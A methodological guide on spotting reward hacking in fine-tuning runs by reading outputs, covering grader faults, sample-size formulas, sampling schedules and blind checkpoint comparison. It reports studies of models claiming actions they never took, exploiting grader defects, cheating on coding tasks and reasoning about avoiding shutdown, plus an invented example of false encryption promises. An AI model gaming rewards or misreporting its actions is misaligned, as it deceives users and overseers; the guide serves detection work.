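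When a new type turns up late, the reader should go back over earlier outputs, since it may have gone unnoticed there. The list is complete only for the checkpoints that produced the outputs. Training changes what the model writes, so the reader should look for new types again in each new evaluation run.

### Rollouts with tool calls

In some jobs the model can call tools, for example to search a database or issue a refund. The final answer is then a small part of the rollout and may be a poor guide to the rest. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which records everything the model wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. A model can write "Your flight has been booked" even though the database contains no reservation.

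The reader follows the rollout in order, checking whether each tool call was needed, whether its arguments were right, and whether the model's next step took account of the result. A model that repeats the same failing call, or responds only to the first line of an error message, has a problem even if it eventually gives a plausible answer. At the end, the reader checks whether the database or file is in the state the customer wanted.

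Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, provide four comparisons that cover most of what can go wrong between the calls and the answer:

- what the tools returned, against the facts the model gave the user;
- the customer's rules, against the model's account of them;
- the customer's rules, against what the model did;
- what the model told the user it had done, against the calls it made.

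For example, a model fails the first comparison if it invents a price, and the last if it confirms a refund it never issued. Someone who reads only the final answer can't make either comparison.

Cao and colleagues applied these checks, and two more about the user's wishes and questions, to three models on τ-bench, a test in which a model acts as a customer service agent for an airline or a shop. The test mostly scores the result. Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model and setting, involved at least one violation. In the shop setting, excluding successes with a violation lowered Mistral Large 3's success rate from 68% to 16% and GPT-5's from 79% to 58%. One recurring fault in GPT-5's attempts was promising an action after the user had confirmed it, then not making the tool call.

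GPT-5 also judged which attempts contained these violations, so the researchers read all 131 airline successes it had flagged and agreed with about 94% to 95% of its judgments. This suggests that few of the flags were wrong, but the researchers read only flagged cases, so they couldn't tell how many violations GPT-5 missed. The scoring is also strict. A small misstatement of policy disqualifies an attempt, just as an unauthorised refund does. Still, a customer who used the test's result as a reward would reinforce all of these attempts.

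A rollout that takes an unexpected route may still be good. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because models often find valid approaches that the designers didn't think of. In a flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the user a better result than the expected solution, but failed the test as written. But Kirgis and colleagues argue that an unforeseen shortcut may stop working after a small change in the tools or setting. The reader can mark such a rollout as good, record the route as a separate type, and look again if it becomes more common.

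The calls can also explain a rise in score that looks real from the answers alone. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts how Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, was about to tell the research team about what looked like a substantial improvement in a newer model. Buleandra opened the transcripts first and saw that the newer model often added LIMIT clauses to its database queries, which cap the number of rows returned. This was reasonable, but it also happened to avoid a defect in the test software. After Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

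Reading every call in a long rollout takes time. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others. They suggest reading about five turns on either side of a particular event, such as a tool error. For a suspected exploit, it makes sense to read the whole rollout, including the original instructions, because the reader can't tell whether the model broke a rule without knowing the rules.

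### Faults in the grader

Sometimes the reader marks one output after another as good and then reveals a column of zeros. The likeliest explanation is a broken grader. Microsoft's warning about mismatched field names, mentioned earlier, has a real case behind it. SkillsMP's *azure-ai-fine-tuning*, a copy of Microsoft's instructions for AI coding assistants, describes a test of reinforcement fine-tuning on maths problems. The grader looked for a field called "reference_answer", but in the data the field was called "answer". The grader received an empty string each time and scored every output 0.0, without raising an error. (Microsoft keeps related guidance in its microsoft-foundry/fine-tuning repository on GitHub.)

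The same mistake can also produce all perfect scores if the grader defaults to full marks. Uniform scores of either kind may also mean that the task is too hard or too easy. SkillsMP's copy recommends running the untrained model's answers through the grader before starting a job. Reading ten of these answers with their scores is usually enough to tell a broken grader from a hard task.

A missing setting causes a similar failure. If the grader expects separate fields, such as the Copernicus label and explanation, the customer has to define that format in the job. Microsoft warns that otherwise the model writes ordinary prose and the grader can't find the fields. Anyone who opens an output will see the problem, but on a chart it looks like the model isn't learning.

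Other faults affect only some outputs and are harder to see in the scores. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing the results of scientific papers. According to Anthropic, one of its researchers found several problems, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After the fixes, the score was 95%. Ambiguous tasks, tasks that were impossible to reproduce exactly, and more restrictive software had also lowered the first score. Kirgis and colleagues cite an estimate of 17% for the effect of the overly strict number matching.

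Anthropic also describes a fault that would be worse in training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that some tasks in one of its tests instructed models to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it. As a result, models that followed the instructions failed, while models that ignored the stated target did better. Using that grader as the reward would teach a model to disregard its instructions. A reader who has the instructions open can catch this fault from a single output that follows them but scores zero.

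The reference answers may also be wrong. When Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline part of τ-bench, they found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the expected actions conflicted with the policy the model had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. To find them, they started with tasks that almost every model failed, especially those where stronger models did worse than weaker ones, and checked each one by hand.

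Removing the flawed tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model passed five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. The rise would be almost exactly this large if models had scored close to zero on the flawed half, so it doesn't show how they would do on corrected versions. Prompts on which every rollout scores zero at every checkpoint may also be flawed, so it's worth reading them early and checking the reference answer as carefully as the model's.

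## Which outputs to read, and how many

At three minutes an output, reading the roughly 500 training rollouts from a single step of OpenAI's sample job would take 25 hours, and that job had 20 steps. Readers therefore have to work from a sample. A small sample will usually include a common exploit but often miss a rare one. Before the job starts, readers can easily calculate the chance that a sample of a given size will include an exploit of a given frequency.

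### The chance of seeing an exploit at least once

Suppose 5% of the outputs at some checkpoint contain an exploit, such as the Copernicus answer whose explanation contradicts its label. That share is the exploit's prevalence, *p*. A randomly chosen output is free of the exploit with probability 0.95. Two are both free of it with probability 0.95 × 0.95, and *n* are all free of it with probability 0.95ⁿ. In every other case the exploit appears at least once, so

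chance of seeing it = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of seeing an exploit at least once, (1 − *p*)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05, which happens when *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). At a prevalence of 5%, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.0513 = 58.4, so the reader needs 59 outputs. An exploit with a prevalence of 10% takes 29 outputs, and one with a prevalence of 1% takes 299.

Disease surveillance uses the same formula. *Baseline molecular surveillance of monkeypox virus in wildlife and exotic animals* applies it to tests of 1,248 stored samples from animals in Thailand, to calculate the chance of finding the virus at various low prevalences. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the chance of at least one positive result is 99.8%.

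The customer has to decide how rare a problem to plan for. A false promise about encryption in 1% of answers could justify 15 hours of reading if Copernicus sends out thousands of answers, but an odd turn of phrase at the same rate may not.

### When nothing turns up

If a reader finds no exploit in *n* outputs, the same formula gives an upper bound on how common the exploit could still be. The largest prevalence *p* that would produce no exploits in *n* outputs at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

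Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from new operations. They say it is a good approximation for samples above 30. For 20 clean outputs, the rule gives an upper limit of 15%, while the exact calculation gives 14%. The rule's upper limit falls to 3% after 100 clean outputs and 1% after 300.

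Some calculators show a higher limit, about 3.7/*n*, because they use the usual two-sided calculation. *single event*, a statistics page hosted by the University of York, explains this calculation, which finds the prevalence that would give a clean sample 2.5% of the time. Either figure is fine if the reader states which one they used.

Reading 100 outputs without finding an exploit doesn't rule out one that appears in 3% of the model's outputs. At that rate, a training step with 500 rollouts would include about 15 rewarded examples of the exploit.

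### Readers who miss exploits

So far the reader has recognised every exploit that came up. Real readers don't. If a reader recognises a share *s* of the exploits in front of them, the reader sensitivity, then each output gives them a chance *s* × *p* of noticing one, and the formula becomes

chance of noticing it = 1 − (1 − *sp*)ⁿ

With *p* at 5% and *s* at 0.5, the product is 0.025, and the number of outputs needed rises from 59 to 119. The table gives the number needed for a 95% chance. The sensitivities are assumed, not measured.

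| Prevalence | Reader recognises all | Recognises 80% | Recognises half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 18 | 29 |
| 10% | 29 | 36 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 186 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |

The upper limit on prevalence after a clean sample grows in the same way, to 3/(*sn*). If a reader misses half of the exploits, the limit after 100 clean outputs is 6%.

A survey of scrapie, a brain disease of sheep, shows the effect. *A descriptive study of the prevalence of atypical and classical scrapie* considers a country that had tested 4,092 sheep when the European average was 0.65 cases per thousand. At that rate, the country had a 7% chance of finding no cases with a perfect test and a 26% chance with a test that detects half of them.

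Stevenson (2021) notes in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* that an imperfect test can also flag healthy animals. For a reader who only wants to know whether an exploit exists, wrongly flagged outputs are a smaller problem than missed exploits, because the reader can recheck the few outputs they flagged. False flags matter more when the reader is counting how many outputs contain the exploit.

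A second reader can help, but usually less than reading more outputs would. If two readers each independently recognise half of the exploits, together they recognise 75%. When 5% of outputs contain an exploit, both readers need to read 79 outputs for a 95% chance of recognising at least one. That is 158 readings, compared with 119 for one reader working alone. If only 20 outputs are available, a second reader is worth having because the chance rises from 40% to 53%.

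All of this applies only when a reader who misses one example of an exploit might catch the next. A reader who doesn't know that the Copernicus policy leaves out encryption in transit will accept the false answer every time, so their sensitivity to that exploit is zero however many outputs they read.

### Twenty outputs in OpenAI's sample log

OpenAI doesn't state how many outputs its sample step contained, but anyone can work it out from the log, which gives both totals and averages for the tokens the grader read:

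- validation: 4,820 tokens ÷ 241 per output = 20 outputs
- training: 120,741 tokens ÷ 241 per output = 501 outputs

Some other training averages in the log fit 510 rollouts better than 501, so the log only supports an estimate of about 500.

The customer could read only the 20 validation outputs. They would then have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of seeing an exploit that occurs in 5% of outputs, and an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of seeing one that occurs in 1%. The last column below gives the chance that the exploit occurs at least once in 500 training rollouts, if the rollouts are independent.

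| Prevalence | Seen in 20 outputs | Noticed, if the reader recognises half | Occurs in 500 training rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 64% | over 99% |
| 5% | 64% | 40% | over 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 10% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 5% | 92% |

Training can therefore reinforce an exploit well before a reader sees it. An exploit that occurs in one output in 200 will probably appear and be rewarded in almost every training step, while someone who reads the whole evaluation run has a one in ten chance of seeing it.

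The customer can narrow the gap by providing more validation prompts. OpenAI accepts up to 1,000, more than enough to look for an exploit that appears in 1% of outputs. The extra prompts won't necessarily slow the job in proportion. In the sample log, evaluating the 20 validation outputs took 102 seconds, while sampling all the training rollouts took 227.

A larger set still has to contain the right prompts. If the Copernicus policy covers every validation question, the contradictory "needs review" answer won't appear.

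### Several rollouts of one prompt

The formula assumes that each output is an independent draw. Rollouts of the same prompt aren't independent, because some prompts lead to exploits more often than others. Anthropic similarly notes that success rates vary by task, and may be 90% on one and 50% on another.

Suppose an exploit appears on only one prompt in ten, and in half of the rollouts for those prompts, so that 5% of all rollouts contain it. Someone who reads one rollout from each of 60 prompts has a 95% chance of seeing it.

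Someone else reads six rollouts from each of ten prompts, also 60 in all. A given prompt yields no exploit if it is one of the nine in ten that never do, or if all six rollouts happen to be clean:

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5⁶ = 0.9016

The chance that the second reader sees no exploit in the outputs from any of the ten prompts is 0.9016¹⁰, or 35%, which leaves a 65% chance of seeing it. Reading 20 outputs from 20 different prompts would have given about the same chance.

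Survey statisticians have a general correction for this, called the design effect. As Stevenson gives it,

*D* = 1 + (*b* − 1) × ρ

where *b* is the number of observations from each group and ρ measures how alike members of a group are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). Dividing the sample size by *D* gives the number of independent observations it is worth. In Stevenson's example, a charity asks whether households still use the stoves it gave them. It visits about 75 households per village, and ρ is 0.20, so *D* is 15.8 and each village of 75 is worth fewer than five independent households.

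In the invented case ρ is about 0.47, so *D* is about 3.4 and the 60 rollouts are worth about 18. This agrees well with the direct calculation. (The design effect describes the precision of an estimate, so for the chance of detection it is only an approximation.)

Many training rollouts come in such groups. AWS recommends eight per prompt for its Nova models. OpenAI doesn't state whether the 500 rollouts in its log also came in eights. If they did, and ρ were again 0.47, they would be equivalent to about 116 independent rollouts.

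In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates how much repeated answers improve an estimate of an average score. If question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, taking six answers to each question instead of one cuts the variance of the estimate by five ninths. Using six times as many questions, with one answer each, cuts it by five sixths. Repeated answers alone can't cut the variance by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

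Miller also warns against pooling all the answers as if they were independent. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found the correct standard error was three times the one calculated that way. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, likewise recommends analysing results by question instead of by answer.

A reader should read one rollout from each prompt before reading a second from any, unless a rollout looks suspicious. In that case, reading the other rollouts from the same prompt helps show whether the answer was a fluke and whether it scored higher than the others.

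Evaluation runs create a similar problem over time, since each one uses the same validation prompts. You learn less from reading answers to the same 20 prompts at five different steps than from reading answers to 100 different prompts, though the repeated prompts do show how the answers change during training.

### Random and targeted samples

In a random sample, every output has the same chance of selection, so the formulas above apply and the reader doesn't need to know what to look for, but finding anything rare requires reading many outputs. A targeted sample uses some signal to pick outputs that are more likely to contain an exploit.

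The most obvious signal is a high score, because an exploit has to earn reward to spread. Suppose a Bedrock customer has saved 500 rollouts from one step, and 50 contain an exploit, including 30 of the 100 with the highest scores. Ten rollouts chosen at random from all 500 have a 65% chance of including the exploit, compared with 97% for ten chosen at random from the top 100.

But an exploit can be reinforced just by scoring above the average for its prompt, as the contradictory Copernicus answer did with 0.75. If only two of the 50 exploits were in the top 100, ten outputs drawn from those 100 would have an 18% chance of including an exploit, much lower than the chance for a random sample of all outputs. Ranking rollouts within each prompt reduces this problem.

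Because evaluation runs repeat the same prompts, the reader can list the prompts whose scores rose most since the last run and read those outputs first. A Copernicus answer that jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 may have become correct, or the label may have changed while the false explanation stayed the same. Many of the gains will be real, and this sample will miss an exploit that was there from the start.

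Length is easy to check, and checking it would have caught both the padded answers in OpenAI's hosted run and the lists of diagnoses. The shortest outputs are worth reading too. In *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) caution that an extreme value may be unrelated to quality. A length check would also miss an exploit that swaps one word for another.

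Customers can also score the outputs with a second grader and read those on which the graders disagree most. Wang and colleagues used a version of this. They planted a known bias in a grader, kept a separate score without the bias, and tracked both the gap between the two scores and how many high-scoring outputs contained the shortcut the bias rewarded. They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which both measures passed a threshold.

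An ordinary customer has no grader known to be unbiased, and two graders that overlook the same flaw will both overrate an answer that has it. A second grader is most useful when it has different information from the first. On the Copernicus job, for example, it could be given the question and the label as well as the explanation.

Advice written for products already in use needs some adjustment here. Langfuse, which makes software for monitoring language models, recommends sampling about 100 records, chosen for "coverage, not randomness", and suggests prioritizing those with low scores. That helps find ordinary failures, but someone looking for exploits should mostly prioritize records with high scores. User complaints, another common signal, don't exist yet.

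If a random sample turns up little, the reader can write new prompts. *How do I surface problematic traces for review beyond user feedback?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) suggests queries that test whether the model follows its instructions. A Copernicus customer who can query a checkpoint could ask it 30 questions about things the policy doesn't mention. In the invented case above, the exploit appeared in half of the rollouts on one prompt in ten. Using only prompts of the vulnerable kind would raise its prevalence from 5% to 50%, and reading five outputs would then give a 97% chance of seeing it.

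### Estimating prevalence from a targeted sample

A targeted sample overstates how common an exploit is, but the reader can correct for this by weighting. Return to the 500 saved rollouts, and suppose the customer reads 40 chosen at random from the top 100 and 20 chosen at random from the other 400:

| Group | Outputs | Read | Exploits found | Each output read stands for | Estimated exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
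| Top 100 by score | 100 | 40 | 12 | 2.5 | 30 |
| The rest | 400 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 500 | 60 | 13 | | 50 |

The raw share is 13 out of 60, or 22%. The weighted estimate is 50 out of 500, or 10%.

The single exploit found in the lower group accounts for 20 of the estimated 50 exploits. Finding none there would have made the estimate 6%, and finding two would have made it 14%. Reading more outputs from the lower group would make the estimate more stable.

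If the customer read none of the other 400 outputs, they would know only that the top 100 contained about 30 exploits, so the true prevalence could be anywhere from 6% to 86%. A random portion makes an estimate possible and can also include exploits that don't affect the signal. Husain and Shankar advise keeping some random records in every batch, to leave a chance of finding failures that the current signals don't describe.

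An output can qualify under more than one signal. The simplest remedy is to put each output in the first group it fits, in an order such as "disagreement", "top score", "unusual length" and "the rest", and then sample at random within each group.

Weighting works here because the customer knows how many outputs each group contains and has read some from each. It becomes less reliable when the sampling method has to estimate the weights. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes an attempt to measure exploits while they are still too rare to sample directly. The researchers trained a copy of the model on exploits, used the copy's reasoning to prompt the original into similar behaviour, and then corrected for how unlikely the original was to reason that way without the prompt. Early in training, the corrected figures were too low by orders of magnitude.

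Even a simple random sample gives only a rough estimate of prevalence. If two of 59 outputs contain exploits, the estimate is 3.4%. The textbook formula gives a 95% interval from -1.2% to 8.0%, although prevalence can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using that formula with fewer than a few hundred data points. An exact interval, which most statistics packages provide, runs from about 0.4% to 12%.

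### When to read

An exploit becomes more common as training reinforces it. Suppose it starts in 0.5% of outputs and its odds (the number of outputs with it divided by the number without) double every ten steps. The starting odds are 0.005 ÷ 0.995, or 0.00503. By step 50 they have doubled five times, to 0.161, a prevalence of 14%. By step 100 they are 5.15, a prevalence of 84%.

The next table applies this to someone who reads 20 outputs every ten steps, starting at step 10. The last two columns give the chance that they have noticed the exploit by each step, treating the readings as independent.

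| Step | Prevalence | Outputs needed for a 95% chance in one reading | Noticed so far, perfect reader | Noticed so far, reader who recognises half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 300 | 18% | 10% |
| 20 | 2% | 151 | 45% | 26% |
| 30 | 4% | 77 | 75% | 50% |
| 40 | 7% | 39 | 95% | 76% |
| 50 | 14% | 21 | over 99% | 94% |
| 60 | 24% | 11 | over 99% | over 99% |

After 80 outputs, a reader who catches every instance of the exploit has probably found one while 93% of outputs are still free of it. A reader who misses half the instances probably finds one about ten steps later. While an exploit is rare, halving the reader's sensitivity has the same effect as halving the exploit's prevalence, so it delays detection by the time the prevalence takes to double.

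The gap between readings matters for the same reason. The odds grow eightfold between step 20 and step 50, so a sensible rule is to read outputs at least once per doubling time. Once a job has gone wrong, a couple of outputs will show it, so a customer who waits until step 100 will easily find the exploit but will have paid for most of the run.

A reader who knew this curve in advance could do better by reading all 100 outputs at step 20, when a prevalence of 2% would give them an 86% chance of finding the exploit. But if the exploit spread 30 steps later than expected, they would have a 22% chance of finding it at step 20 and no reading budget left for later steps.

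The onset of hacking is hard to predict. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs in which small models solved programming problems and could cheat in one of two known ways. They defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts cheated. The onset varied between repeated runs with identical settings, and models that cheated more at the start didn't necessarily reach it sooner. The learning rate, prompt order and number of rollouts per prompt also changed it.

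For eight sets of settings, Deng and colleagues used five complete runs to predict the median onset in five others. The predictions were off by 24% on average. Their simulator, fitted to runs of a smaller model, reduced the error to 11%, but it needs a record of how often the model cheats on each prompt, which few hosted customers have. (The simulator applies its updates on a logarithmic scale closely related to odds, which gives the doubling illustration some support. The size of its updates varies with what the model happens to sample.)

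Wang and colleagues found that the onset of hacking varied even more between exploits. In the six runs where the model learned the planted shortcut, hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In two other settings it never began. Shortcuts that tended to accompany good answers in the first 60 steps took hold sooner. On one data set, certain favoured words were slightly more common in good answers and hacking began at step 116, while self-praise was less common in good answers and hacking began at step 478. Harmless habits that accompany good early answers are therefore worth noting, because training may reinforce both together.

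Once hacking began, the frequency of the shortcut rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in all but one of these runs.

Step numbers don't transfer from these experiments to a hosted job, which may use larger batches and far fewer steps. The evaluation run is a more practical unit. A schedule based on the illustration, and on how unreliable it is, might look like this:

1. Before training, read about 100 outputs from the untrained model to learn what its ordinary faults look like.
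2. At every evaluation run, read about 20 outputs, half of them random and half targeted, each from a different prompt where possible.
3. When a new pattern turns up in a high-scoring output, search for it in the outputs already saved, and read more from the next run.
4. Read an extra batch if the reward, the output length or the number of reasoning tokens changes suddenly.
5. At a pause, and again before deployment, read a random sample large enough for the rarest exploit that would matter, such as 59 outputs for 5% or 299 for 1%, and more if readers are likely to miss it.

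For a job with ten evaluation runs and a final sample of 59, this comes to about 360 outputs, or 18 hours at three minutes each. If there is less time, reading fewer outputs per run is better than skipping runs.

Teams that monitor finished products follow a similar pattern. hamel.dev's *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) recommends reviewing at least 100 new records at a time, typically every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 a week between those reviews, focusing on outliers. It also recommends an extra review after an incident or when metrics drift. These intervals are too long for a model in training, which can change much more in an afternoon than a finished product does in a month.

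### Published sample sizes

Providers say little about how many outputs to read, and several of the numbers they do publish are for something else.

| Source | Number | What it is for | Basis given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None ("a representative set of prompts") | Reading before deployment | None |
| Microsoft | 10–100 samples | A baseline evaluation, and a first training set | None |
| AWS | 100–200 examples | A first training set | None |
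| Anthropic | 20–50 tasks | A first set of tests for an agent | Early changes have large effects |
| Husain and Shankar | At least 100 records, the first 30 unaided | Reading to find failure types | Experience |
| Husain and Shankar | 100–200 labelled examples per failure type | Building and checking an automated grader | Experience |
| Langfuse | About 100 records | Reading to find failure types | None |
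| hamel.dev | At least 100 per review, 10–20 a week between | Monitoring a finished product | Experience |

Microsoft's figure of 10 to 100 samples is the easiest to misapply, because it is meant for measuring how well the model performs before training, so that the customer can tell later whether it improved. Microsoft also advises inspecting outputs throughout training but doesn't say how many. A customer who read only ten would have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit only once it appeared in 26% of all outputs.

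None of these sources reports an experiment that measured what people missed when they read different numbers of outputs. The best-supported numbers come from the formula, and they are only as reliable as its assumptions about independence and the reader.

By that standard, the common advice to read about 100 outputs is reasonable. If the outputs are chosen at random and come from different prompts, a reader who recognises every instance of an exploit has at least a 95% chance of noticing one that appears in 3% or more of outputs, and a 63% chance if it appears in 1%. A reader who recognises only half of the instances has a 95% chance if the exploit appears in 6% of outputs.

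Anthropic's reason for starting small also makes some sense, since a change that affects most outputs will be visible in 20. That reasoning applies to an agent that suddenly starts failing half its tasks. But a sample of 20 can miss an exploit in its early stages, when it affects very few outputs and the customer would most like to find it.

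## Comparing checkpoints side by side

Some changes are hard to notice in the outputs of a single checkpoint. Suppose a late Copernicus checkpoint ends many explanations with "Copernicus is also SOC 2 compliant", a reference to a common security standard. If the base model (the model before training) added this sentence to 3 of 30 answers and the late checkpoint adds it to 22, including answers about passwords, the grader has probably been rewarding it. A reader who saw only the late checkpoint would probably take the sentence for harmless padding, because it is true according to the policy.

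Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) tested how much a comparison helps. The researchers altered a model in small ways, such as making its answers about 10% longer or changing how it indented Python code, and had a language model look for the change. The investigating model almost always did better when it could also query the unaltered version. In one test with both versions, it noticed that one indented code by two spaces and the other by four. With only the altered version, it instead reported that the model named nearly every dog and cat "Barnaby". Human readers may benefit more or less, but they also can't tell that an answer is 10% longer than usual without knowing the usual length.

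Average scores can also hide changes. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) describes a training run on programming problems in which 85 of 542 first attempts changed between steps 15 and 30. Three problems went from failed to solved and three from solved to failed, so the number solved stayed the same.

### Setting up the comparison

A customer who can still query the checkpoints can compare them like this:

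1. Choose about 30 prompts that aren't in the training data, before seeing any outputs. Include ordinary questions and some that might invite an exploit, such as questions the Copernicus policy doesn't cover.
2. Generate several outputs per prompt from the base model and from an early, a middle and a late checkpoint. Use the same instructions, tools, length limit and temperature (the setting that controls how much the outputs vary).
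3. Choose one main comparison, such as early against late, and pick one output per prompt at random from each of the two checkpoints.
4. Have a script hide the checkpoint names and decide at random which output goes on the left.
5. Judge each output alone, then decide which is better and note how they differ.
6. Reveal the checkpoints, and then the rewards, only after judging the last pair.

Both checkpoints need the same prompts, because otherwise one may look better only because its prompts were easier. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that a student who gets 60% on last year's exam may only have had easier questions than one who gets 50% on this year's. The checkpoints' identities also need to stay hidden until the reader has finished every pair. A reader who learns after three of 30 pairs that the late checkpoint tends to use bullet points will recognise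 it in the other 27.

The comparison includes a middle checkpoint because a behaviour can rise and then fall during training. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 prompts to 16 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained reasoning about things like avoiding shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. The share of answers that did was 25.0% before preference training and the reinforcement learning that followed it, 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning, and 11.8% at the end. Someone who compared only the first and last checkpoints would have missed the rise.

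The choice of base model also affects the comparison. In that experiment, preference training had already raised the share to 38.2% before reinforcement learning began, so reinforcement learning added only six more prompts by step 200. The peak is less certain than the final fall because the judgments of a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched GPT-4o's on only 55% of the answers at step 200, compared with 88% at the end.

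### Why to draw several outputs per prompt

Two outputs from the same checkpoint can differ a lot. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, a model solved 72 problems in each of three runs that differed only in random sampling, but the results of any two runs differed on 15 to 24 problems. A reader who compares checkpoints using one output per prompt could easily mistake such differences for effects of training.

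Wang measured how much of the uncertainty in model comparisons comes from this randomness and how much from the choice of questions. Randomness usually contributed more, because the same questions tend to be hard for similar models, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out when both models answer the same questions. In one comparison of two training runs on software problems, the difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per problem. When Wang averaged over five consecutive checkpoints, the difference rose to 3.5, which is much stronger evidence that it is real.

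This changes the earlier advice to prefer new prompts over repeated outputs, which was for finding an exploit at one checkpoint. In Wang's example, the standard error from randomness in the answers was about six times that from the choice of problems. At that ratio, sampling five answers per problem would cut the variance by 78%, almost as much as using five times as many problems (80%).

Generating extra outputs costs little, but reading them takes time. A customer can generate three per prompt from each checkpoint, use one from each for the blind comparison, and read the others only when a difference appears. If the step 30 answer falsely promises encryption in transit and the step 15 answer doesn't, the reader checks the spare outputs. Finding the false promise in all three outputs at step 30 and none at step 15 would suggest a real change, but finding it in one output at each checkpoint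 would not. Comparing 30 pairs means reading about 60 outputs, which takes three hours at three minutes each.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model give nearly the same answer each time, but it can hide an exploit. Alparslan and colleagues tested this way, always taking the model's most probable next word. An exploit that appears in a third of normally sampled answers might never appear at temperature zero, so it is safer to test at the temperature clients will get.

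It also helps to include a few pairs whose outputs both come from the same checkpoint. Google DeepMind ran this check on its investigating model, which rarely reported a difference between identical models. If human readers describe a "new habit" in several of these pairs, it is probably chance variation.

### Recording which is better and what changed

A comparison can show which output is better and what changed. Both are worth recording, because the late checkpoint may be better overall and still have learned an exploit. The invented record below compares one pair of outputs for the question about encryption in transit.

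| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Left, judged alone | Good. Says encryption in transit needs confirming |
| Right, judged alone | Bad. Label is "needs review" but the explanation promises encryption |
| Better output | Left |
| Reason | The policy doesn't support the promise on the right |
| Features of left | None |
| Features of right | Contradicts label; mentions SOC 2 |
| Revealed at the end | Left is step 15, right is step 30 |

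Reviewers can record the better output as left, right or tie, and tick a separate box if both are bad. Without that box, a poor answer that wins can look acceptable. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in Indian languages, human judges picked a winner in 53% of the pairs in which both answers contained made-up information.

Readers should note features even when they don't affect which answer they prefer. The SOC 2 sentence might never change a reader's preference, so only the counts would show that it had spread.

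Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, describe each difference with two numbers:

- frequency = pairs in which one output shows the feature more strongly ÷ all pairs
- accuracy = pairs in which the expected model shows it more strongly ÷ pairs in which either does

Suppose the SOC 2 sentence appears in only one of the two outputs in 21 of 30 pairs, and in 20 of those 21 the late checkpoint wrote it. The frequency is 21/30, or 70%, and the accuracy is 20/21, or 95%. A rare exploit can have a low frequency and perfect accuracy. When Kempf and colleagues compared a model trained on risky financial advice with its original, harmful advice showed up in 3.4% of pairs, but always from the trained model. A single combined number would have made this difference look minor.

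Kempf and colleagues used language models to find differences in answers to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users, then tested those differences on 500 new prompts. They needed new prompts because anyone who reads enough outputs will find some pattern that is due to chance. For the same reason, a reader who notices the SOC 2 sentence in the 30 pairs should count how often it appears in answers to other prompts.

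Some of the differences they found were large. The risky-advice model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the share of answers containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. But they missed the main change in a model that other researchers had trained to assume its user was female, because few of the prompts brought out that assumption. Google DeepMind's investigating model missed it too, because the prompts it wrote didn't bring out the assumption either. It reported instead that the answers had become shorter and plainer.

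Training can also make unrewarded habits more common. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model for 25 steps to play Diplomacy, a board game that depends on negotiation. The model got 0.02 points for each message it sent during certain phases. As training went on, it sent more duplicate messages, and it also wrote more duplicate diary entries, which earned no points. Someone reading only one late game might have dismissed the diary entries as a glitch.

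Their study also shows how little a reader can learn from a single pair. They gave 32 volunteers pairs of short excerpts, one from the first five training steps and one from the last five, and asked which came later. Without a hint, the volunteers were right about 48% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers then gave them one of 18 hints about what had changed, and accuracy rose with eight of the hints and fell with ten. A hint that the model increasingly divided the map into "your area" and "my area" raised accuracy to 100%. A hint about foreign languages lowered it to 20%, partly because several of the excerpts contained none. Each figure is based on only a handful of answers. The excerpts were also just 250 tokens from games of about 50,000, so readers with full answers to the same prompt should do better. Still, counting a feature over many pairs is safer than relying on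 an impression from a few.

### A worked example

In the hypothetical Copernicus run from earlier, validation reward rose from 0.66 at step 15 to 0.77 at step 30. Suppose readers compare one pair of outputs from these checkpoints for each of 30 prompts, and prefer the step 15 output on 21 prompts and the step 30 output on the other 9.

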